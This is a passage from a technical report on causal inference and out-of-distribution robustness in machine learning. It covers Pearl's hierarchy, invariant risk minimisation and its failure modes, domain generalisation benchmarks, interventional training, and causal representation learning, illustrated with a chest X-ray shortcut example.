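The records do narrow the range of possible values for P(disease | do(tag)). Forcing the tag changes nothing for the 500 patients who already have it, of whom 450 are sick. The other 500 might all fall ill or all stay healthy if tagged, so the probability lies between 45% and 95%, which is too wide a range to exclude either world. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate bounds of this kind.

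### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines these levels using a structural causal model, which is a set of functions, one for each recorded variable, plus a probability distribution over unrecorded background factors. Each function computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and some of the background factors.

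Running the functions unchanged gives the first level, the pattern in passively collected records. The second level describes the results of an intervention do(X = x), which replaces the function for X with the constant x and keeps the other functions the same. The third level describes what would have happened to the same patients, with the same background factors, if something had been different.

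Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented drug that helps patients who are naturally resistant to a disease and harms those who aren't. Doctors prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients develop.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who didn't take it |
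| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody did |
| Imagining | Of those who died without it, how many would have survived with it? | 2% |

The records make the drug look beneficial, but giving it to everyone would kill more people than withholding it from everyone.

A developer can reach even the third level for a trained model by running the model on the same scan with and without the tag, but nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

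### The causal hierarchy theorem

One level "collapses" to a lower one if the answers at the lower level determine every answer at the higher level. If the level of interventions collapsed to the level of observations, any two models that agreed on what the records look like would also agree on the result of every intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the levels almost never collapse. More precisely, in the space of all structural causal models over a given set of variables, where models that agree at all three levels count as one, the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero. Such models exist, but the chance of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution over that space is zero.

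This "almost" applies only to the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, so it doesn't matter that the real world wasn't drawn at random. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every model, another one exists that produces identical observational data but responds differently to some intervention. The result assumes that each variable has finitely many values and that there are no causal cycles.

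The proof constructs the rival model. If the variables are related, a single hidden factor can produce all of them with the observed frequencies, and no variable in the rival model affects any other. If they are unrelated, the rival model includes an effect that does not show up in the records. For example, suppose half of the patients receive a treatment and half recover, with no correlation between the two. Treating everyone would still raise recovery to 75% if a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment and none of them receive it.

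Without further assumptions, passive records will always leave some questions about interventions open, but the theorem doesn't rule out answering other causal questions. The theorem also applies only to passive records. A language model trained on reports of clinical trials has learned from other people's interventions, a source of causal knowledge that the scans lack.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs similar pairs of models for problems in which each action affects the next situation, as it does in driving. Health records can be worse still. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) derives a limit on separating a patient's physiology from the way a hospital delivers care. Since the records don't contain the physiology itself, they may leave even its statistical association with an outcome undetermined, and the causal effect along with it. (A later section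 covers attempts to recover such unrecorded variables.)

### Why a more powerful network doesn't help

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what a neural network can represent from what it can learn. Neural networks can approximate practically any function, but this does not guarantee that a large enough network will learn the true causal model. The paper defines a neural causal model, which has one network per variable. Each network receives the variable's direct causes and some random numbers, and networks may share random numbers to represent a hidden common cause.

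Xia and colleagues prove that every structural causal model has a neural one that matches it at all three levels, and that the hierarchy theorem still applies to these neural models. One neural model would reproduce world A exactly and another world B. Both would fit the table perfectly, so the training loss would not favour the right one.

Their solution is to assume a causal graph. An algorithm then checks whether the graph and the records together determine the effect of an intervention and, if they do, estimates that effect.

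### What can fill the gap

**A known causal graph.** If the graph includes every common cause and the records cover all of its variables, the effect of any intervention follows from the records. The formula multiplies the probability of each variable given its direct causes, leaving out the variables that someone sets:

P(v | do(x)) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ).

This gives P(disease) = 50% if the arrow is disease → tag and P(disease | tag) = 90% if the arrow is reversed, and the arrow's direction is the only information missing from the table.

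Bareinboim and colleagues warn that most real situations involve unrecorded common causes. They describe two models that have the same graph, including a hidden common cause, and produce the same records. But when the first variable is forced on, the probability that the second is on is 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other. Backdoor adjustment, the calculation that CausalVAD borrows, can work with an incomplete list of causes, but only if the recorded ones block every path by which a common cause links the two variables.

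Data can refute part of a causal graph, because a developer can test whether two variables are independent once a third is known, as the graph implies. But the chains X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X imply the same independence, even though X affects Y in the first and Y affects X in the second. Jakobsen's doctoral thesis, *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), concludes that causal inference from observational data always needs some assumptions that those data cannot falsify, and that these assumptions rest on expert judgement.

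Some methods try to infer the graph from the records. They commonly assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data is due to the graph's structure rather than coincidence. This assumption fails if, say, a drug lowers a risk directly and raises it by the same amount through a side effect. Even when it holds, the data usually narrow the graph only to a group of candidates that imply the same independences, as Worlds A and B do.

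**Restrictions on the mechanisms.** A researcher might assume that each effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Jakobsen notes that the data then identify the causal graph if the function is curved and the noise is normally distributed. Roughly, this is because a curve fitted in the wrong direction leaves errors that vary with the input. The researcher can check whether the errors look independent in only one direction, but she can't check whether the real mechanism has the assumed form or whether there is a hidden common cause. Such a restriction doesn't help with the tag, because each variable equals the other with a random 10% of cases flipped, so the same kind of noise fits in both directions.

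These methods have also relied on shortcuts. In many simulated benchmarks, variables further down the causal order vary more, so an algorithm can guess the order from the variances, but nothing suggests that real systems follow this pattern. Jakobsen, who was on the team that won a 2019 competition on finding causal links in simulated time series, acknowledges that the team's methods exploited it. He describes later work showing that some algorithms lost their apparent superiority once researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance.

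In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets the treatment, which removes every arrow into the treatment in the causal graph. A very small trial would be enough to tell the two worlds apart. Suppose a researcher tags 20 people at random and concludes that she is in world B if at least 15 of them turn out to be sick. She would be wrong about 2% of the time in world A and 1% of the time in world B. With passively collected records, she could do no better than guess, however many she had.

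A trial still assumes that the intervention changes only what it is meant to change, and that its participants resemble the people the model will serve. Researchers can partly check the first assumption, for example with a placebo, and the second by comparing the two populations. Jakobsen lists ethics, cost and practicality as reasons a trial may be impossible. Records from several environments can sometimes partly replace a trial, as the next section explains.

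### Certifying agreement without finding the true model

A developer may not need to know the true model if all the remaining candidates predict the same effects for the interventions that matter. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, September 2026) turns this idea into a procedure.

The first result is a proven lower bound on the worst-case error of any method that doesn't use interventions. In the two worlds, the best compromise is to predict that 70% of patients will be sick after someone forces the tag on, which is off by 20 percentage points in both. In general, the worst-case error is at least half of the largest disagreement between two candidates that fit the data. More data doesn't reduce this error if the cases that would distinguish the candidates never occur.

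Interventional Separation Selection (ISS) starts with every candidate model that fits the observations. It finds an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, carries it out on the real system and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. Each intervention has a score that reflects how far it departs from what was observed. ISS stops when no permitted intervention up to a chosen score can separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate makes the same predictions as the true model for all permitted interventions up to that score, including those ISS did not carry out.

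Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the second digit; otherwise it selects the third. The label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could rely on colour alone. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers changed a single digit or its colour, the networks' predictions differed from the shape-based label 26% of the time. When one digit in ten had a random colour, that rate fell to 3% with enough training data.

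On 18 networks built for the audit, with ten images for each, ISS needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify a network's output to within 0.05. The certificates covered changes of up to half the colour range and a limited set of permitted colours. All 1,728 runs in which the true description of the network was among the candidates produced a correct certificate.

These certificates show what a network's output depends on, not what the label depends on, so ISS will certify a network whether it reads colour or shape. ISS was easy to run because a developer can query a network as often as she likes. Using it to learn what causes pneumonia would mean intervening on patients.

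A certificate can also be void without warning. Three of the networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate description relied on. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit directly, and the cost limit was doubled, 97% of runs ended with a void certificate. All the candidates described the unit the same way, so ISS never tested it. Adding twenty random interventions revealed that 69% of these certificates were void. The networks were also designed to have one internal unit per digit. Ordinary networks spread such information over many units, and a developer would first have to find it.

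### What wide robustness would require

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that a model needs causal knowledge to cope with a wide enough range of new conditions. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how far its expected score falls below the best achievable one. An agent with zero regret under a large set of shifts must have learned the causal model of its environment, or at least the part that affects its score. An agent with small regret must have learned an approximation of that model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret and which may miss weak causal links.

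The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent must call a patient sick or healthy without seeing the scan. It is told that someone will tag all the patients with probability q and will otherwise cure them all. The chance that the patient is sick is then 0.9q in world B and 0.5q in world A. In world B the best agent switches from "healthy" to "sick" when q passes 5/9, and in world A it never has to switch. An observer who varied q could therefore work out the tag's effect. "Learned" means only that the agent's decisions contain this information, so the agent need not store anything that looks like a graph.

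The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it cannot observe. A local intervention fixes, shifts or otherwise changes a variable without regard to the others.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score. Diagnosis can meet this condition, but driving does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended.
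- Some change in the environment must alter the best decision.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities, as when a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least as much causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment, and who must make good decisions there without experimenting first.

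Together with the hierarchy theorem, this means that passive records alone cannot guarantee such wide robustness. Some unlabelled data from the new conditions could help. For example, if the disease is known to have become more common because of an outside change, tags will become more common in world A but not in world B.

Most developers need much less. Suppose a sign in the lungs matches the disease 95% of the time in both worlds, regardless of any change to the tag, and its errors are independent of the tag. A model that uses only this sign stays 95% accurate under every intervention on the tag. It also has zero regret if all errors are equally bad, because the sign multiplies the odds of disease by 19, while the tag multiplies them by at most 9. No one can tell from its decisions which world it is in, so the theorem doesn't apply. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller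 set of shifts will still have learned some causal knowledge, but they leave open how much.

The model avoids this problem only because of how harmful its errors are. Suppose instead that doctors want to treat anyone whose chance of disease is above 10%, and someone has put the tag on every scan. A patient whose lungs look clear then has a 5% chance of disease in world A and a 32% chance in world B. The doctors should treat this patient only in world B, but they cannot determine from the passively collected records which world they are in.

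## Learning features that hold across environments

A feature that causes a disease at one hospital should also cause it at another, unless something there changes how the disease arises. A correlation that comes from one hospital's habits need not hold elsewhere. Comparing data from several hospitals might therefore reveal a shortcut that would go unnoticed in data from only one.

The two worlds of the previous section show how. In both, 90% of tagged patients at the first hospital are sick. A second hospital tags patients differently. In world A, where the disease leads to the tag, its staff tag 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. Half of its patients are sick, as at the first hospital, so only 70% of its tagged patients are sick. In world B, where the tag causes the disease, the second hospital tags 80% of its patients, compared with half at the first, and 90% of tagged patients are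 still sick.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure for recorded variables. They assume that the outcome Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, with the same distribution of random noise. Everything else may vary. The procedure has three steps:

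1. For every subset of the recorded variables, including the empty one, test whether its relation to Y is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

In world A, the tag fails the test because its relation to the disease changed. The empty subset passes because half of the patients at each hospital are sick, so the procedure reports no causes. In world B, the share of sick patients rises from 50% to 74%, so the empty subset fails. The tag passes, and the procedure correctly reports it as a cause.

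If Ŝ is the reported set, S* the true set of direct causes and α the error rate of the tests, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds because the true set passes the tests with probability at least 1 − α, and when it passes, step 3 can't report anything outside it. The procedure errs toward reporting too little. With a single environment, for example, the empty subset always passes, so the procedure reports nothing.

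The researcher doesn't need to know how the hospitals differ, but the differences must not act directly on Y. If the second hospital in world A kept the original tagging practice but served a sicker population, with 80% ill, then 97% of its tagged patients would be sick, compared with 90% at the first hospital, and both subsets would fail. The researcher could at least tell from this failure that an assumption is wrong. Peters and colleagues also mainly consider cases where Y and the other variables have no hidden common causes.

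The procedure doesn't suit images. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and a scan has far more than twenty pixels. Pixels are also the wrong variables, since the causal relations hold between the things in the picture. For diagnosis, a list of direct causes would leave out the lung shadow, because it is an effect of pneumonia.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a version for neural networks, usually shortened to IRM. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. IRM looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible at every hospital:

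minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every environment e.

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The objective has two levels, because checking the condition for any candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem at each hospital. That is too slow in practice, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

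Here Φ produces the model's whole output, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is large when scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss at some hospital. Suppose a tag is right 90% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another, and the model always follows it with 85% confidence. Multiplying the model's log-odds by 1.27 at the first hospital and by 0.80 at the second would minimize the loss, so there is a penalty at both. There is no penalty for a model that follows a lung sign with 75% confidence if the sign is right 75% of the time at both hospitals. λ sets the penalty's weight.

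Like other domain generalisation methods, IRM needs to know only which hospital each scan came from.

The best-known test uses coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but the experimenters reversed 25% of the labels at random, so a model that classifies perfectly by shape is right 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green to match the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, the colour matched the label in only 10% of images.

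| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM performed nearly as well as the model that had no access to colour. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which a developer would not have. When Kamath and colleagues tried random settings, IRM still clearly beat ERM on this task. But choosing among the IRM networks by their results in the training environments would have picked one with a higher test loss than a model that gives the same noncommittal answer to every image.

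### Three hospitals and ten features

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the result also holds in new environments if there are enough training environments and they vary enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments a classifier needs. In its model, each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and dₑ environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. All features are normally distributed around averages that depend on the label, and the input is a linear mixture of them. The model assumes unlimited training data, so any failure comes from the objective.

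*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that the best predictor using only the invariant features is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if the number of environments E is greater than dₑ, the number of environmental features. When E ≤ dₑ, another solution satisfies the IRM condition while using dₑ + 1 − E independent combinations of environmental features. This solution has a lower loss than the invariant predictor, so minimizing the IRM objective favors it.

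With three hospitals and ten environmental features, such as the sharpness and brightness of the scans, 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 independent combinations of features remain available as shortcuts. In the simplest case, where the features are equally noisy everywhere, a combination escapes detection if it separates the sick from the healthy equally well at all three hospitals. The second and third hospitals must each match the first, which gives two equations in ten unknowns and leaves eight independent combinations. The developer would need at least 11 hospitals to rule them all out.

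A smaller case shows what such a combination looks like. The numbers give how far sick patients' scans lie above a midpoint on average, and healthy patients' scans lie equally far below it:

| | Sharpness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hospital 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hospital 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither feature is stable between the first two hospitals, but their sum is, so IRM would use it. Adding the third hospital shows that the sum is unstable too, and with three hospitals and two features, no other combination is stable across all of them. This may also be why IRM worked on the coloured digits, which had two environments and only one misleading feature. Nobody knows how many environmental features a chest X-ray has, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that such features usually far outnumber the environments in complex data.

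For nonlinear networks the results are worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on almost all training examples and uses them on the rest, which adds almost nothing to the penalty. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every example. If the cues are reversed strongly enough there, it is wrong about 97% of the time or more. Avoiding this requires training environments that roughly cover the conditions of use, and in that case ERM should do about as well. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on the penalised objective, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

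### When IRM does worse than ordinary training

Kamath and colleagues reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one version, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere. Colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. They calculated the exact squared loss of each method's solution:

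| Environment | ERM | IRM, exact condition | IRM, practical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour wrong 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The exact condition selects shape alone, as intended, but the solution under the practical penalty depends on colour even more than ERM's does. The penalty tests only whether rescaling the whole output would reduce the loss, and a particular mixture of shape and colour passes that test no matter how often colour is wrong. Adding any number of environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time doesn't change the outcome. In actual neural networks the harm was smaller, and IRM and ERM had about the same test loss on this version of the task.

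The exact condition can fail too. Kamath and colleagues describe environments with two features that each have a stable relation to the label but can't be combined into a stable predictor. IRM uses the feature with the lower training loss, which can have the higher loss in other environments. In small samples, chance differences between hospitals also make even a stable relation look slightly unstable. In one example, a strict version of the penalty rejected every useful predictor when the error rates moved by half a percentage point or less.

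### Cues that every training hospital shares

All these methods detect a shortcut by a change in its relation to the label, so they can't detect one whose relation is the same at every training hospital. Chest tubes, which show that doctors have already treated a pneumothorax, are a likely example. If every training hospital uses them about equally often, a tube indicates the condition with the same reliability everywhere. The tube then satisfies the IRM condition as well as the lung's appearance does, and a model trained with IRM will use it because it lowers the loss. Adding hospitals with the same practice wouldn't help, for the same reason that more records from one hospital couldn't separate the two worlds. Invariant causal prediction would at least not report the tube as a cause, since it reports only variables that appear in every set that passes its invariance test.

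*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports an experiment with the coloured digits that added a third training environment to the usual two. When colour correlated with the label in the same direction as in the other two, but less reliably, accuracy in the reversed test environment stayed far below accuracy elsewhere. Most of that gap closed only when the correlation in the new environment was reversed, so that it contradicted the shortcut.

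The tagged scans at the start of this report are an even harder case. One hospital tags every scan and the other tags none, so no tag value appears at both. A model that gives tagged patients a 90% chance of pneumonia and untagged patients a 10% chance is the best tag-based model at both hospitals. IRM would accept it, even though the hospitals differ so much. Kamath and colleagues cite work arguing that IRM has an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

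IRM can also reject a good feature. Suppose that at every hospital, a lung sign is present in 95% of patients with pneumonia and absent in 95% of those without it. Where half of the patients have pneumonia, a patient with the sign has a 95% chance of having the disease. Where only 10% have it, the chance is 68%. The sign is equally accurate at both hospitals, but the best classifier based on it differs, so IRM penalises it. Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that the disease is equally common everywhere. But prevalence can vary widely, as in Zech and colleagues' study, where pneumonia appeared in 34% of X-rays at one hospital and 1% at another.

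### Large comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that new methods looked good partly because researchers tested them under different conditions. They built DomainBed, a shared test with seven datasets, nine methods and three rules for choosing a model, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best published results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes their finding that no method in the comparison beat ERM by more than 1%. It also cites a 2025 finding that ERM++, a better-tuned version, beat all recent specialised methods on the same test. In PACS, one of the usual datasets, a model trained on three styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, has to recognise objects in a fourth. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026)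 lists average accuracies on PACS of 85.5% for ERM, 83.5% for IRM, 84.4% for Group DRO and 86.2% for CORAL, another specialised method.

These results are less surprising if the pictures contain enough information for a person to label them correctly. Arjovsky and colleagues expected ERM to do well in such tasks, because the core features determine the label and a shortcut adds no information. In the coloured-digit task, however, the reversed labels made colour more informative than shape. Predicting a biopsy result from a scan that only partly reveals it is closer to the coloured-digit task.

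In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks. The table gives average accuracy in environments absent from training. For the two action tasks, it covers models that use video and sound.

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the new environment |
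|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is consistently the best. MBCD, for example, was the best method for kitchens but the worst for motors. Some gains were larger than "marginal" suggests, though. When the networks trained on several environments, MOOSA and JAT both had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons. MOOSA, which gives the network extra exercises such as predicting one kind of input from another, gained 1.0 to 8.3 points. JAT, which trains the network to hide which environment an example came from, gained 0.5 to 4.1 points. The last column shows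 how much remained out of reach for every method.

The benchmark *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026) is closer to the original finding. No alternative training objective significantly beat ERM overall, and several did significantly worse in one of the two settings. ERM++ had the largest average gain in that setting, 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

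Some evidence from hospital images favours specialised methods over ERM. *PhaseAT* (2026) reports results on Camelyon17 tissue slides from hospitals held out of training: 77.9% accuracy for ERM, 81–82% for recent specialised methods and 85.7% for its own method, which alters the structure of the training images in controlled ways and trains the network to give stable answers. These are the developers' own results, but the gap to ERM is much larger than in DomainBed. The method also builds in an assumption about how hospitals' images differ, instead of inferring the differences from the training hospitals alone.

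As with groups of patients, a good average over environments can hide a bad worst case. In an example from *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), one model is wrong 30% of the time in every environment, and another is never wrong in half of the environments but wrong 50% of the time in the others. ERM selects the second model because its average error is lower.

### Training with some interventional data

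Hospitals differ in ways that nobody planned, but when someone sets a variable at random, as in a randomised trial, the developer knows that the variable is independent of its usual causes. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) uses this independence in a training method called RepLIn.

Suppose A causes B, and a network has to predict both from the same input. In ordinary data, B helps predict A, so the features the network uses for A may contain information about B. In the interventional data, B does not help predict A. RepLIn penalises any statistical dependence between the features for A and the features for B, but only on the interventional examples. A second term rewards features that stay closely related to their own labels, because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by learning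 useless features.

Sreekumar and Boddeti first tested this on artificial points arranged like the blades of a windmill. A determines a point's blade and B its distance from the centre. B equals A except in interventions, which set B at random. A is harder than B to infer from a point's position. When 400 of 40,000 training points came from interventions, ERM predicted A correctly for 99.97% of ordinary points but only 58.6% of interventional points. The next table gives accuracy on interventional points for different shares of interventional training data. "Resampled" means that training gives interventional and ordinary examples equal weight.

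| Interventional share | ERM | ERM, resampled | IRM | Group DRO | RepLIn, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 78.4% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% | 86.4% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 73.6% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 78.2% | 80.1% | 88.5% |

Knowing what the intervention did gave RepLIn a 6 to 9 point advantage over the best method in the table that treats interventional data as another environment or group. Without resampling, RepLIn lost this advantage when the share of interventional data was 5% or less.

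The method needed more interventional data when the causal graph was larger. With five variables and interventions on three of them, RepLIn raised accuracy on one variable from 79.7% to 95.4% when half of the data was interventional, and from 76.2% to 78.8% when 30% was interventional. At 10% and 5%, it did slightly worse than resampled ERM in nine of 12 comparisons. In tests on face photographs and online comments, RepLIn lost less accuracy under intervention than resampled ERM did, but Sreekumar and Boddeti simulated those interventions by choosing which examples to include.

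They also prove, for a linear model, how much interventional data is enough for training to favor the robust solution over another that satisfies the penalty equally well. If B equals A in ordinary data and all the variables and noise terms have the same variance, it is enough for one third of the data to be interventional. If B equals twice A, the guarantee requires half. Smaller shares may work in practice, as they did for the windmill.

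RepLIn requires the developer to know which variable someone set and what normally causes it. This would be easy for the hospital tag, because staff could toss a coin before each scan to decide whether to print it, and no patient would be affected. Sreekumar and Boddeti motivate their method with a different case, a model that detects pneumonia partly from the fluid that pneumonia can cause around the lungs. Interventional data for that model would require patients whose amount of fluid someone had set at random.

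## Causal representation learning and the interventions it needs

A chest X-ray records pixel brightness, while doctors reason about quantities such as the size of the heart or the amount of fluid around the lungs. Invariant causal prediction and similar methods need someone to measure those quantities first. Causal representation learning tries to learn both the quantities and the causal relations among them from the images.

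In the general form of the problem set out by von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, latent variables V₁ to Vₙ shape the data, but nobody records them. They influence one another along the arrows of a causal graph. A mixing function f then turns them into the observed data:

X = f(V).

For an X-ray, the mixing function f covers everything from how tissue absorbs the beam to the scanner's electronics. The method must recover the latent variables, the graph and f from X alone.

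The data can't determine which variable to call V₁, or whether to measure it in centimetres or on some other scale. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore accept a solution if each learned variable is a rescaled version of exactly one true variable and the arrows match. They prove that interventional data can't narrow the answer any further.

If causal representation learning worked on X-rays, a developer would have separate variables for the lungs, the heart and the hospital's tag. She could then check which of them are stably related to the disease.

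### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose that a scan depends on two independent latent variables, heart size Z₁ and lung opacity Z₂, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by any angle θ:

W₁ = Z₁ cos θ + Z₂ sin θ

W₂ = −Z₁ sin θ + Z₂ cos θ

Each new variable has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is −sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the W pair has the same distribution as the Z pair. A model built on W can rotate W back to Z and then apply the true mixing function, so it produces the same scans with the same frequencies.

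With a 45-degree rotation, W₁ is proportional to the sum of heart size and lung opacity, and W₂ to their difference. Z and W would fit any number of scans equally well, but W would be useless to a developer who wanted to know whether the model relied on the heart.

This problem need not arise when the variables are not normal and the mixing function is linear, because a rotation then changes their distribution. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) credits a 1994 paper by Comon with showing that independent variables are identifiable in the linear case. If the mixing function can be nonlinear, the problem returns, because one can stretch each variable until it is normal, rotate the pair, and stretch the results back. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites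 Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 proof that independent variables are not identifiable under nonlinear mixing without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues gave a similar proof in 2019 for methods that try to split images into independent factors.

Causal links between the variables add another ambiguity. Suppose heart size V₁ affects fluid V₂, with V₂ = V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is noise independent of V₁. A model could describe the same scans with V₁ and U₂, the amount of fluid beyond what heart size predicts. Because V₁ and U₂ are independent, the model's graph would have no arrow, even though enlarging the heart increases the fluid. Even if a researcher recovered V₁ and V₂, passive records would fit either direction of the arrow, as in the problem of the two worlds.

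Interventions are not always necessary. Squires and colleagues list earlier results showing that passive data are enough to identify the whole graph when the model is linear, the noise is non-normal, and each latent variable has two "pure children", meaning observed variables that depend on that latent variable alone. In a scan, this would require measurements that respond to the heart and no other latent variable, and someone would have to know that they exist.

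### What an intervention on a hidden variable reveals

Squires and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its direct causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence, though the variable's value may still be random. A do-intervention fixes the variable at one value. A drug that weakened the heart's effect on fluid would be a soft intervention on fluid, and a device that set each patient's fluid level at random would be a perfect one.

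A simplified version of the argument by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows why perfect interventions help. Take two sets of scans, both from perfect interventions on V₁. In the first set V₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and in the second its mean is 1. All other variables follow their usual mechanisms in both. Now ask how much more likely a particular scan x is in the second set than in the first. The other mechanisms contribute equally to both probabilities and cancel. So does the unknown mixing function, which leaves

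p₂(x) / p₁(x) = exp(v₁ − ½).

A researcher can estimate this ratio from the scans alone by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the sets are the same size, the log-odds of a perfectly trained classifier equal v₁ − ½, so the classifier recovers V₁ even though nobody measured it.

With a soft intervention, the ratio would also depend on the causes of V₁, so the classifier's output would mix V₁ with its causes. The argument also applies to each variable separately. A developer who could randomise only the scanner's brightness setting could isolate that setting but would learn nothing about how to separate the heart from the fluid.

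### One perfect intervention per variable in linear models

Squires and colleagues prove that when the causal relations and the mixing function are both linear, one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with a passive dataset, is enough to recover the graph and the mixing function. In the worst case, every variable needs an intervention, because if one has none, a different model may fit all the data equally well. One soft intervention per variable reveals only which variables are upstream of which others, leaving some direct arrows unknown.

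They illustrate the worst case with two latent variables and two sensors. In one model, Z₂ affects Z₁:

Z₁ = −Z₂ + noise, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.

In a rival model, Z₁ and Z₂ are unconnected:

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂.

Each noise term has variance 1. The table gives the variance of X₁, the covariance of the two sensors and the variance of X₂. The first two rows come from Squires and colleagues, and the third adds a perfect intervention on Z₁.

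| Data | Connected model | Unconnected model |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 20, −16, 13 | 20, −16, 13 |
| Variance of Z₂ reduced to ¼ | 8, −7, 6.25 | 8, −7, 6.25 |
| Z₁ set at random with variance 1 | 8, −6, 5 | 20, −16, 13 |

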